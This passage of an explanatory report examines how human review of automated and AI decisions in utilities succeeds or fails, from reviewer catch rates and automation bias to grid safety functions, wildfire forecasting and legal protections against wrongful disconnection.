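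The study's participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Some participants overrode its recommendations in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred, which undid part of that system's benefit. The EU Policy Lab's summary of the study (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

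This is discouraging for Article 14's approach, because a plain warning about the generic system didn't make people less likely to follow its recommendations. The study doesn't give a catch rate, because a biased recommendation could still point to the applicant who had added up more numbers, and participants had a financial reason to choose that person. In interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, the researchers found that people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The participants also asked for better guidance on when to override.

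The findings apply most directly to a utility's own recruitment. A clerk who reviews disconnections has an advantage over the participants, who had only six characteristics to go on, because the clerk can phone the customer. But each clerk in the workload example makes 300 choices a day, while the participants made 12, so fatigue and habit could affect the clerks far more. The experiment is a weaker guide to control-room staff, who watch a continuous process instead of choosing between cases.

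### How a reviewer can make the system worse

Reviewers who catch some of a model's errors can still increase the total number of wrong decisions. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 10% of the wrong ones but also overturn 1% of the right ones. They correct 20 errors and introduce 98, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 278.

Using the symbols of the cost test, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

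p·d > (1 − p)·f

The left side is the share of decisions that reviewers correct, and the right side is the share that they wrongly overturn. The inequality becomes harder to satisfy as the model improves. If the model is wrong only 0.5% of the time and reviewers still overturn 1% of its right decisions, they will wrongly overturn about two decisions for each one they correct, even if they catch every error. That may still be acceptable for disconnections, where overturning a right decision only means that a customer in arrears keeps their supply. It would be harder to defend if overturning a right decision did as much harm as letting a wrong one stand.

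Crootof and colleagues, three law professors, explain more generally how this happens. Policymakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to make up for it, expecting the person's flexibility to complement the machine's speed and consistency. The professors call this the MABA-MABA trap, after the lists engineers have long made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination can just as easily have the weaknesses of both. The person may slow the machine down and add biases of their own, while the machine may work too quickly for the person to make an informed decision.

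One example, the Boeing 737 Max, involved conventional automation rather than AI. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the US aviation regulator, so the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about the system. The pilots were in the loop, but neither their training nor the cockpit gave them what they needed to correct the fault.

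Chiodo and colleagues try to make such differences precise with an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their analysis, the outside source is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results, apart from simply stopping the program. They distinguish three arrangements:

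- In trivial monitoring, the person can stop the program but can't otherwise affect its result.
- In endpoint action, the program asks one real question at the end, and the person's answer is the result.
- In involved interaction, the program asks more than one real question and continues its work with the answers.

A clerk who can only approve or stop a disconnection is doing trivial monitoring. The term understates the role's importance, because a wrongly listed household needs someone to stop the order, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that this can be a crucial safety role. A clerk who chose between disconnection, a payment plan and a home visit would be performing endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the clerk might answer the program's questions about whether anyone had reached the customer, then whether a medical note was still current, and the program would revise its proposal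 after each answer.

The paper also sorts failures into five categories. The disconnection examples in the table are invented.

| Where the failure arises | Causes that Chiodo and colleagues list | Example in a disconnection review |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Erroneous output, unexpected input | The model gives a high score to a customer whose payments went to the wrong account |
| The workflow | Too little time, too little power | The clerk has 27 seconds and needs a manager's signature to stop the order |
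| The interface | Incomplete output, poor design | The screen omits the note about a medical device |
| The person | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | By late afternoon the clerk approves every score above 0.90 |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or social expectations | The regulator expects four people to examine 1,200 cases a day |

Several problems can occur together, as they did in March 2018, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian. The software detected the person 5.6 seconds before the collision but spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying them as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about a human reaction time. She had been looking down for nearly six seconds, after 19 minutes in which she had not needed to do anything. She alone bore legal liability, although the software and the company's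 safety culture had also failed.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each question lets the person contribute facts and see part of how the program reached its result. They concede that a long series of questions can hide shallow engagement and makes it harder to establish whose input caused a failure. Their case is theoretical. The five categories come from consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, which they compared with existing research. The categories are a useful guide to where failures can arise, but not to how often they occur.

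### Override rates and planted errors

The override rate is easy to count but hard to interpret, because it combines the errors reviewers catch with the correct decisions they wrongly override. It equals p·d + (1 − p)·f, where p is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, d is the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers override, and f is the share of correct decisions they override. Suppose three teams each review 1,200 cases, of which 24 are wrong, and each team overrides 24. All three have an override rate of 2%, but they may have caught different numbers of errors.

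| Team | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Catch rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 50% | 24 |
| C | 0 | 24 | 0% | 48 |

All three teams override 2% of the machine's decisions. Team A leaves no wrong decisions, Team B leaves as many as there were before review, and Team C doubles the number.

Even a few overrides can matter a lot. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) examines decisions in which one person chooses an algorithm to pursue a policy, such as reducing unemployment, and another makes the final decision about each individual. In an experiment on a standard machine-learning dataset, the second person had a significant effect on the outcome even when the number of recommendations they could change was limited. If the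 two have different aims, or the second doesn't know what the first intended, overrides can work against the policy. For example, a clerk who spares sympathetic customers may undo a manager's effort to treat all districts alike, and the override rate would not reveal the problem.

To measure the catch rate, a company needs cases in which it already knows that the output is wrong. It can plant them among the ordinary work. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. The usual 95% interval is

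0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.136

or roughly 46% to 74%. That is enough to conclude that these reviewers are above the 22% at which review broke even in the earlier example, but too imprecise to tell whether a new screen has raised the rate from 60% to 65%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side would take about 370 planted errors.

The formula assumes that the 50 errors are independent and equally hard to catch, which won't be quite true. The estimate for any one reviewer is also too imprecise to be of much use. If each of the four reviewers receives about 12 of the errors, the interval for one person extends about 27 points either way, so a manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would mostly be punishing that person for bad luck.

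Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the company plants accounts with impossible dates, reviewers can catch them all and still miss a misdirected payment. The planted errors also have to be spread thinly. Fifty in one day's 1,200 cases would outnumber the 24 real errors expected at a 2% error rate, and reviewers would soon notice something unusual. Spread over 20 working days, the same 50 would be about one case in 480.

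The company should also plant some correct outputs to measure how often reviewers overturn them. It must use test accounts or block the resulting commands, because otherwise a planted error that a reviewer misses could cut off service to a real home.

### Designs that help reviewers

One remedy for automation bias is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the model's output, which also lets the company measure the bias directly. Suppose a company tests reviewers on 100 cases with planted errors. The reviewers judge 70 correctly on their own, but switch to the model's wrong recommendation in 25 of those. Deferring to the model has lowered their catch rate from 70% to 45%.

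The Commission's experiment gives some reason for caution about this remedy. Participants stated which characteristics they valued before they saw any recommendation, and they still followed the biased system as readily as the fair one. But they stated only general preferences and did not judge each pair of applicants beforehand, so this was a much weaker version of the remedy. Judging first also requires reading the file, which nobody can do properly in 27 seconds. A company with limited staff could apply the remedy to a sample of cases, or to those where an error would do the most harm.

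Explanations and warnings are cheaper, but the evidence that they help is poor. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings about an algorithm's accuracy had limited effect. The Commission's participants had both an explanation of each grade and a warning about discrimination. An explanation helps mainly when the reviewer can check it against something else. "No payment for four months" is useful to a clerk who can search for a misdirected payment, but for a clerk who can't, it only makes the recommendation more convincing.

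Specific instructions are more promising, and the Commission's participants asked for them. A clerk told to "use your judgement" has to guess how much disagreement the company will tolerate. A clerk told to stop any disconnection when a customer suddenly stops paying after years of regular payments knows what to look for and that stopping disconnections is part of the job.

A workload limit forces a company to acknowledge how many cases its staff can properly review. If a proper review takes ten minutes, four people can complete 168 cases a day, which is 14% of 1,200. The company then has to hire more reviewers, choose the 168 most important cases to review, or stop claiming that a person reviews every case. A limit won't help much if managers continue to reward speed, as Cigna's monthly scorecards appear to have done. A scorecard based on the team's catch rate would give reviewers a reason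 to use the extra time.

A second reviewer can raise the catch rate considerably if the two work separately. If each catches 60% of errors and either can stop the decision, together they catch 1 − 0.40² = 84%, assuming their misses are independent. Suppose instead that a quarter of the errors leave no trace in the file and each reviewer catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 72%. Calling the customer would then help more than having a second person read the file.

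Second reviews also take time from first reviews. If the four reviewers examined all 1,200 cases twice, they would have 42 seconds per review, and the 60% catch rate might fall. They would also overturn almost twice as many correct decisions. Two separate reviews make more sense for a small group of cases with severe consequences, such as homes where the company's records mention a medical device.

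## Safety decisions in networks and plants

In networks and plants, the time available largely determines what a person can do about a wrong decision. When a tree brings down a power line, equipment has to cut the current in about a tenth of a second, so nobody can review that decision first. By contrast, a clerk can usually delay disconnecting a customer for ten minutes without harming anyone.

### How much time a person has

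A person can approve a decision in advance if the delay does no harm. If the system has to act at once, a person can still supervise it, as long as harm develops slowly enough for them to step in:

T > n + u + a

Here T is the time between the error and the harm, n is the time the person takes to notice the error, u is the time to understand it, and a is the time to act. Suppose a control-room operator needs two minutes to notice that a pump is running too fast, five to work out why and three to slow it down. The operator can prevent a burst pipe that would take half an hour to develop, but not one that would take four minutes. If there is too little time for approval or supervision, people can only set limits beforehand. The times in the table are rough and vary between networks.

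| Decision | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the current to a damaged line | Milliseconds | Set limits in advance |
| Use batteries to cover the sudden loss of a power station | About a second | Set limits in advance |
| Tell power stations to raise or lower their output | Minutes | Approve a plan and supervise the instructions |
| Refill a reservoir | Hours | Approve |
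| Turn off power lines before a windstorm | Hours to days | Approve, after a second opinion |
| Replace an ageing transformer | Weeks to months | Approve, after inspecting it |

A protective relay measures current and voltage, and signals a circuit breaker to open when the readings look like a fault. On a major line, the relay and breaker usually finish within a few cycles of alternating current, which last 20 milliseconds each in Europe. A person could not react in that time. Most relays follow fixed rules, but engineers are exploring AI for faults that those rules detect poorly. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by an engineering committee, lists neural networks for detecting high-impedance faults among the emerging applications. In such a fault, a broken wire might lie on dry ground and carry too little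 current for an ordinary relay to detect.

Operators have more time when balancing supply and demand, but still not much for each instruction. The UK government's figure of over 200,000 control-room instructions appears to cover one month, June 2025, which would average about one every 13 seconds. Several operators share the work, and one decision can generate many instructions, but checking each instruction separately would still be impractical. It is more useful for an operator to approve a plan for the next half hour and watch for departures from it.

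Companies should review AI recommendations thoroughly when choosing which equipment to build or replace, even if they want to decide quickly. Ofgem advises companies not to base a major investment on a recommendation that nobody can explain or challenge.

One piece of equipment can involve both fast and slow decisions. A relay acts in milliseconds, but an engineer may have spent a week choosing its settings. If AI proposes new settings, the engineer can still take a week to check them.

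### From a recommendation to a moving pump

Operational technology consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as valves, breakers and pumps. The main official guidance on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with partner agencies. It divides a company's systems into levels, from sensors and valves at the bottom, through local controllers and control-room software, to office networks at the top. Predictive models are typically used in the lower levels and language models on the office networks.

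Suppose a water company uses a model to recommend pump speeds, and a pressure sensor is stuck at 3 bar while the true pressure is 6 bar.

1. The sensor sends its reading to a local controller, which passes it to the control room's software.
2. That software sends a copy of the data to a separate computer, where the model runs. The model has no direct connection back to the pumps. CISA prefers this arrangement because an attacker who takes over the AI then has no permanent route into the control network.
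3. The model calculates that the pressure is too low and recommends raising the pump from 70% to 95% of full speed.
4. The recommendation appears on an operator's screen. The operator can compare the reading with a second gauge further down the pipe. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, including their own senses.
5. If the operator approves the change, the command goes through the ordinary control system, which caps the pump at 85%. Engineers set this operating limit when they installed the pump.
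6. The pressure keeps rising. At 8 bar, a separate switch with its own sensor and wiring stops the pump.
7. A standby pump takes over on the fixed schedule that the company used before it bought the model, and an engineer looks for the fault.

The switch in step 6 is an independent safety function. It detects one dangerous condition and puts the equipment into a safe state, whatever the main control system commands. The switch can be very simple, but it must not share the faults of the system it guards against. If it had relied on the stuck sensor, it would have read 3 bar and let the pump run.

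The value of independence is easy to calculate. Suppose the company now lets the model adjust the pumps directly every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, and one adjustment in 10,000 is dangerous.

| Safeguard | Dangerous adjustments that get through each year |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 |
| A person who catches 60% of them | 4.2 |
| An operating limit that blocks 90% | 1.05 |
| The same limit, and a switch that fails 1% of the time | 0.01, or one in about 95 years |
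| The same limit and switch, but 5% of the dangerous adjustments come from a faulty sensor that the model, limit and switch all use | 0.54, or about one every two years |

Five minutes is plenty of time to check one adjustment, but the person has to check 288 a day, and almost all are fine. If the same equipment had to act within milliseconds, the person would catch no bad adjustments, but the limit and switch could still work if engineers had made them fast enough. At high speed, people contribute to safety mainly by choosing the limits, testing the switch and looking for shared faults.

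Limits block speeds that are always dangerous, but they don't block a speed that is within the normal range and wrong for that particular night. A safety function can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. Stopping a pump protects the pipe but may leave a hospital short of water, and opening the breaker on a healthy power line pushes its current onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload. Engineers have to work out a safe state for each piece of equipment, because switching it off is often the wrong choice in an essential service.

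AI that only raises alarms can also cause trouble. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators, and advises companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 10,000 readings, of which 10 come from faulty equipment. If it detects 99% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy readings, it produces about 110 alarms, only about 10 of them real. Operators who have dismissed ten false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alarm even if it is real, which is the opposite of automation bias and just as dangerous.

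### What the authorities advise

CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published their guidance on 3 December 2025. The voluntary guidance advises companies to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, to test AI away from live equipment, and to keep the ability to switch off AI features in suppliers' products. It also advises them to define the level of performance below which a process returns to a non-AI system.

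The guidance's firmest warning is about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They can produce plausible falsehoods, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input may produce different answers. The agencies are also unsure whether current methods of explaining AI outputs are good enough for industrial equipment.

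For AI in general, the agencies advise companies to limit its active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They cite safety and delay, since an AI system may be too slow for equipment that needs strict timing. Adding a person can't fix the delay, because people are slower still. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. For a circuit breaker, a sensible approach would be to let AI propose settings, have an engineer approve them, and leave the split-second action to conventional equipment.

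The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper notes that researchers have studied AI for decades, that many new products have appeared recently, and that running the grid is becoming more complex. The paper can inform operators but, unlike a NERC standard, doesn't bind them.

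In September 2026 the British government published Lucy Yu's independent review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, which recommends clear governance for increasingly autonomous AI and a move to AI-enabled, "risk-based" operation. Operators would continually assess how likely each disruption is and how much damage it would do, instead of always preparing for the same worst cases. According to the review, this should cut costs while maintaining or improving reliability. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports target dates of 2035 for operating the grid this way and 2036 for planning it. The review also proposes a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network.

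Risk-based operation could weaken one of the safeguards in the pump example. Suppose a fixed rule limits a power line to 1,000 megawatts, so that it could take on extra current if its neighbour failed. On a calm day, a model might estimate that such a failure is very unlikely and allow 1,200 megawatts. This saves money if the model is right, but if it has missed an approaching storm, it will have relaxed the limit in the conditions engineers designed it for. Because the limit now depends on the AI, the network needs another limit that the model can't change, such as a relay that trips when the line overheats.

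### Forecasts that decide

A forecast can amount to a decision. If a company turns off a power line whenever the forecast fire risk passes a certain level, the forecast determines the outcome, much as SCHUFA's score did for borrowers. Forecasters therefore share responsibility for the shutoff, though their job titles may not suggest it.

Californian utilities sometimes turn off power lines in dangerous weather to keep them from starting fires. PG&E, one of the state's largest utilities, describes in a set of slides how its models contribute to these shut-offs. A weather model forecasts hourly conditions for the next 129 hours, and machine learning adds local detail. The company uses more than 30 years of weather data to train models that estimate the chances of an outage and of a fire. It feeds the results into its shut-off models and into separate models of how a fire would spread. With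 more than five days' notice, its meteorologists and managers have time to question an odd result.

In an October petition for an inquiry, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel argued that recent California wildfires were ten times bigger than a utility's AI had forecast, and that reliance on AI weather models had compromised storm response in other states. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*, which reports the petition, gives no source for either claim.

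The first claim appears to come from a Reuters report about a single fire. Citing company documents reviewed by Reuters, McLaughlin and Kearney wrote that in the days before the Eaton Canyon fire broke out in January 2025, Southern California Edison's internal forecasts had underestimated its potential size by a factor of ten. The utility had upgraded its fire modelling with better computing, new datasets and AI, so calling the result "an AI forecast" is a simplification, and the error can't be blamed on the AI without knowing which part of the model failed. Reuters reported that the modelling factored into the utility's response to the January fire threats, but this doesn't establish that a better forecast would have changed the response.

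An error of that size can easily change a decision, though. Suppose turning off a group of lines would cost customers $1 million, and leaving them on carries a 0.2% chance of starting a fire. If the model predicts $200 million of damage, the expected loss is $0.4 million and the company leaves the power on. If the fire would really be ten times bigger and do ten times the damage, the expected loss is $4 million and the company should turn the power off. Even a reviewer who checked the arithmetic would approve the wrong decision. A rule that puts human life before cost doesn't determine the right choice either, because a shut-off also endangers people who need electricity for medical equipment.

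Very large fires are hard to forecast partly because they are rare. A draft white paper in a rulemaking by the CPUC, California's utility regulator, discusses a statistical model in which the average fire gets larger as more data come in, and most losses come from the very largest fires. An invented record of 40 fires illustrates why:

| Size of each fire | Number of fires | Total area burned |
|---|---|---|
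| 100 acres | 27 | 2,700 acres |
| 1,000 acres | 9 | 9,000 acres |
| 10,000 acres | 3 | 30,000 acres |
| 100,000 acres | 1 | 100,000 acres |

The largest fire accounts for 71% of the area burned. If the record had ended before that fire, the average would have been about 1,070 acres instead of 3,540. A model could forecast the other 39 fires perfectly and score very well on a test that counted every fire equally, but miss most of the area burned.

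After the January 2025 fires, California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety asked the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board whether utilities' risk models adequately represent realistic extremes. The board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026), a final staff draft, treats how utilities use the results as a key part of that question. This is useful because a model of typical fires may be fine for deciding which trees to trim first but dangerous for deciding whether to turn off the power tonight. For the shutoff decision, a reviewer should see the worst plausible forecasts as well as the average. PG&E's slides mention a set of nine forecasts, and if one of them predicts extreme wind, the average of all nine could easily hide it.

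The claim about storm response is much weaker. The petitioners named no state, utility or storm, so nobody can check it. They also mentioned reports that conventional weather models had predicted the extent of a storm in February more accurately than AI models. But they acknowledged it was unclear whether any utility in the north-east had used AI forecasts for that storm. Neither statement documents a case in which AI delayed repairs.

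The danger is still plausible because utilities must call in repair crews before a storm arrives. If a storm causes 3,000 faults and each crew can repair three a day, 500 crews will finish in two days. If the company calls in only 200 because the AI forecast was mild, the work will take five days. A meteorologist has time to compare the AI forecast with a conventional one a day or two before the storm, and can call in extra crews if the two differ widely.

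### When the operator has to take over

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The UK government's document says they may also become less able to diagnose failures or challenge the system's decisions, especially if their company depends on outside suppliers. Neither document measures how quickly this happens, but a rough calculation suggests how much practice people could lose.

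Suppose an operator makes 60 adjustments a day and works 200 days a year, which comes to 12,000 adjustments. If AI makes 98% of them instead, the operator makes only 240 a year. These will probably be the hardest ones, since the AI hands over the cases it can't handle. New operators would have to learn on difficult cases without having done the easy ones first.

A sudden handover makes this worse. For example, a storm might damage several lines and some sensors might stop reporting. The AI can then no longer estimate the state of the network, and it returns control to an operator who has had a quiet night. The operator has to find out which lines are working, what the AI changed in the past hour and which of its commands are still in progress. If this takes ten minutes and the network needs a correction within one, the operator has been warned too late, like the driver of the Uber test car.

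CISA calls for AI-enabled processes to revert to traditional automation or manual control if something goes wrong. Traditional automation is the better choice when time is short, because a conventional controller can immediately hold pressures or voltages steady while the operator assesses the situation and takes control of one part of the system at a time. The AI should start no new actions once its data become unreliable, and the operator's screen should list the AI's recent changes.

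Operators also need regular practice without the AI. If the operators in the example worked one shift in ten without it, each would make about 1,400 adjustments a year instead of 240. The company would lose about a tenth of the AI's benefit, which seems reasonable if it keeps operators able to run the network without it. Ordinary shifts contain few emergencies, though, so operators would have to practise those on a simulator.

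Several companies could also lose their AI at the same time. The UK government gives the example of one cloud provider running the optimisation systems of both the national system operator and major generators. If that provider failed, control room staff across the country could all have to take over at once, and they couldn't count on each other for help.

### Speed and approval

The strongest argument for faster automation is that the electricity system is outgrowing manual control. Britain now has millions of small sources of power, and energy minister Martin McCluskey argued in a speech that "the only way" to handle them in real time is to use AI (*Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*, 2026). *AI for the Grid*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, argues that AI should suit the electricity sector particularly well because the sector has plentiful data and clear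 measures of success, such as price and reliability. Delay is also a problem because a network that responds slowly has to keep more power stations in reserve, and a person who hesitates during an emergency may let an outage spread.

But some of the clearest benefits so far come from AI that advises people. Xinhua reports that Open Climate Fix, a British start-up, halved the errors in the national system operator's solar forecasts, which saves £30 million a year in reserve costs. This saving did not require anyone to give up control of a power station. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, similarly describes machine learning as a way to give operators recommendations so that they can make faster and better-informed decisions.

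AI can still provide early warnings when a person must approve its alerts, as fire detection in Arizona illustrates. Pano AI uses cameras and AI to look for smoke, and a person confirms each fire before an alert goes out. Scientific American quotes a manager at Arizona Public Service, a utility and Pano AI customer, who said the system had sometimes beaten emergency callers by 10 to 25 minutes. He also pointed out that the cameras miss fires outside their view. When the AI gains that much time, a short human check takes up little of it and can spare fire crews a trip to a cloud of dust.

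The same check would be useless for an instruction that goes out every 13 seconds. In that case, it would be more honest to let the software act within limits that the operator has approved. McCluskey was enthusiastic about AI but warned against introducing vulnerabilities that nobody has fully explored. Limits that the AI can't change are one protection against them.

The UK government suggests transferring responsibility in stages, beginning with "shadow operation", in which the AI makes decisions that nobody carries out and engineers compare them with what the operators did. To be 95% confident that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, a company would need about 30,000 independent decisions, none of them dangerous. At one every five minutes, that takes 104 days, but decisions so close together are far from independent. A trial in mild weather also wouldn't show how the AI handles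 storms, so before letting it act alone in bad weather, the company would have to test it on records of past storms or wait for new ones.

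## Decisions to cut off, limit or restore supply

A disconnection for an unpaid bill usually follows weeks of letters and reminders, so a company has time for a person to check it, but the number of cases makes this difficult. American utilities cut off home electricity for unpaid bills 13.4 million times in 2024, and home gas 1.7 million times, according to the *2024 Residential Utility Disconnections Report* (2026) from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). They also sent electricity customers 94.9 million final notices, about seven for every disconnection, and reconnected 11.4 million accounts.

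The EIA's totals include 13.4 million disconnections among 143 million customers, but one account can appear several times, so the share of households that lost power may be below 9%. The totals also don't show how many disconnections were mistakes. If 1% were, that would be 134,000 in a year.

The Energy Equity Project's *From Fame to Shame….And Back Again?* (2026), a campaign article, gives a lower figure for 2024, 10.3 million, but counts only shut-offs that state utility commissions oversaw. The EIA also surveyed city-owned utilities and cooperatives, which many commissions don't regulate. Much of this was unknown before the EIA's survey, and 22 states still don't require utilities to report household disconnections, according to the Energy and Policy Institute. The number has probably risen since. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an analysis showing that disconnections increased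 in at least eight of 11 states between 2024 and 2025, and Kasler (2026) reports an increase in Ohio in *More Ohio households lost power because of nonpayment in the last year*.

### From a bill to a remote switch

Software can take an account from the first bill to disconnection without anyone opening the file. The table shows an invented but typical case.

| Step | What the software does | How an error can enter | Who can still stop it |
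|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | Turns a meter reading into a charge | Somebody types 4,812 instead of 4,182 | A billing clerk, if the customer sends a photograph of the meter |
| Missed payment | Marks the account overdue | The bill is in the name of a tenant who has left | A clerk who checks who lives there |
| Risk score | Estimates the chance of non-payment | The score includes the previous tenant's debts | Usually nobody in a single case |
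| Reminder | Sends texts and letters | The phone number is out of date | A call-centre worker, if the customer calls |
| Payment plan | Proposes instalments | It ignores what the customer can afford | An adviser who asks |
| Disconnection list | Selects accounts to cut off | The customer disputes the debt, or nobody recorded a medical need | A reviewer with time to phone |
| Remote switch | Sends a command to the smart meter | The customer paid after the software made the list | Staff who can cancel the command |
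| Reconnection | Restores supply after payment | The payment doesn't match an account | A call-centre worker or field engineer |

An early error produces later records that seem to confirm it. The mistyped reading adds 630 units to the bill. The customer refuses to pay, the software marks the account overdue, the score rises, and a payment plan based on the wrong amount fails. A reviewer who opens the file at the disconnection stage sees a large debt, a missed payment, a high score and a failed plan, which look like four separate reasons to disconnect. All four come from one typing mistake, which the reviewer can find only by going back to the meter reading.

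Lists also go out of date. If 2% of the customers on a list of 600 pay, complain or report an illness each day, about 35 entries will be wrong after three days. The software should therefore recheck payments, complaints and medical notes just before it sends each command. A fixed rule can do this reliably if somebody has entered the new information.

Disconnection often involves two companies. The Energy and Policy Institute explains that in most of Texas, the retailer bills the customer and requests the disconnection, and a separate network company carries it out. When a customer tells the retailer about a ventilator, the network company will know only if the retailer passes the message on.

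Remote switching removed a conversation with the customer that sometimes prevented mistakes. In Memphis in the early 1970s, the city's utility posted a bill about four days after reading the meter and a final notice after about 24 days. Four days later, a meter reader came to cut off the electricity. He was supposed to leave it on if the customer showed him a receipt, said a payment was in the post, or had not paid because of illness. A company that uses smart meters to cut off homes remotely has to arrange that conversation some other way.

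### The right to reach somebody who can correct a bill

The Memphis procedure still failed one family. Willie and Mary Craft bought a house that had once been two homes and had two sets of gas and electricity meters. For about a year they received two bills a month, partly because the contractor they hired to combine the meters did the job incorrectly. The utility cut off their service five times. Mary Craft missed work to visit its offices, but nobody gave her a satisfactory explanation or told her whom else to ask.

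In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Crafts by six votes to three. Under Tennessee law, a utility could cut off a customer only for good cause, such as failing to pay a correct bill. The court held that customers therefore had a property interest in continued service, which the government may not take away without due process, meaning fair procedure. A city utility is part of the government, so before cutting anyone off it must:

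- tell the customer that a procedure exists for disputing the bill;
- let the customer put the complaint to a designated employee who has the power to correct errors.

The utility had credit counsellors and managers who could settle disputes, and it handled 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973. But one of its officers conceded that it had never given customers a description of the process. Customers relied on word of mouth to find the right person.

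The court decided how much procedure was due by weighing the customer's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the utility. The cost test for prior review uses similar terms. The justices thought that even a short loss of heat or water could threaten health, and they considered the risk of a wrongful cut-off significant, "given the necessary reliance on computers". They cited New York figures showing that 16% of the complaints the state commission investigated led to an adjustment in the customer's favour. The share of all bills that were wrong would be much lower, because people who complain are more likely to have a wrong bill.

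The dissenting justices thought a homeowner didn't need instructions on how to complain, and could always pay the bill and claim a refund. The majority answered that many people can't afford to pay a bill they don't owe while they wait for a refund. The majority's view seems right, especially as a customer facing disconnection is unlikely to have much spare cash.

The ruling requires a utility to review only the disconnections that customers dispute. The meeting can be informal, but the employee must have the authority to change the bill. A chatbot that can only explain the bill would probably not be enough, and neither would a clerk with the same limits. The court didn't decide whether customers are entitled to an impartial decision-maker or a written decision. Frierson Graves, the lawyer who had argued the utility's side, later published the utility's new notices and procedures as a model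 for other cities (*Termination Procedures and the Due Process Clause as Applied to Municipal Utilities*, 1980).

Customers of private utilities can't usually rely on this ruling. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co* (1974), Catherine Jackson of York, Pennsylvania, argued that her electricity company had cut her off without proper notice, a hearing or a chance to pay. The Supreme Court rejected her claim because the constitutional guarantee binds only the state. Extensive regulation and a monopoly didn't make a private company part of the government, and the state commission hadn't ordered the company to disconnect people. In a dissent excerpted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the usual reasons for leaving private firms free of constitutional duties were "not relevant when the private company is the only electric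 company in town".

State rules fill part of the gap. In the 1970s, New York already let customers dispute a bill with the company and then with the state commission, without losing supply in the meantime. In Tennessee, a utility that cut off a customer over a disputed bill had to pay damages if the bill turned out to be wrong. Many states also restrict disconnections in dangerous weather or for people with serious illnesses. These rules vary widely, and experts told the Inquirer that the South has few such protections.

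Some state rules exempt utilities that the Craft ruling covers. Masum (2026), in *What the Data Says About Electricity Shutoffs During Sweltering Texas Summers*, reports that Texas's rule on disconnections during heat advisories exempts city-owned utilities and cooperatives. A customer of a city-owned utility in Texas therefore has a constitutional right to dispute the bill but isn't protected by that rule, and a cooperative's customer may have neither protection. Even in July 2024, the month with the fewest disconnections, utilities nationwide cut off electricity 967,012 times.

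### Origin Energy's automated payment plans

The clearest case of automation going wrong in this area involved Origin Energy, one of Australia's largest energy retailers, which automated parts of its programme for customers in financial hardship. The system applied fixed thresholds and deadlines, so it was not AI. In *Australian Energy Regulator v Origin Energy Electricity Ltd* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia described three processes that broke the law between January 2018 and October 2021.

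| What the system did | Customers | Times | Customers later disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised instalments when energy use went up, unless the customer called within three days of a text message | 4,183 | 4,462 | None reported |
| Cancelled a plan after a missed instalment and, if it was the first such cancellation in a year, started a new one on the same terms | 87,506 | 105,905 | 43 |
| Cancelled a plan if the customer didn't respond to attempts to discuss a larger increase, even if they were still paying | 11,959 | 12,870 | 23 |

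The second process used up a legal protection against disconnection. Australian rules require a retailer to offer a customer in hardship two payment plans within 12 months before it can disconnect them for not paying, and the plans must take account of what the customer can afford. Suppose someone on a plan of A$60 a fortnight could pay only A$40. After a missed instalment, an adviser might have reduced the plan to A$40. Origin's system would instead have set up another A$60 plan, which was likely to fail as well but would still have counted as the second of the two.

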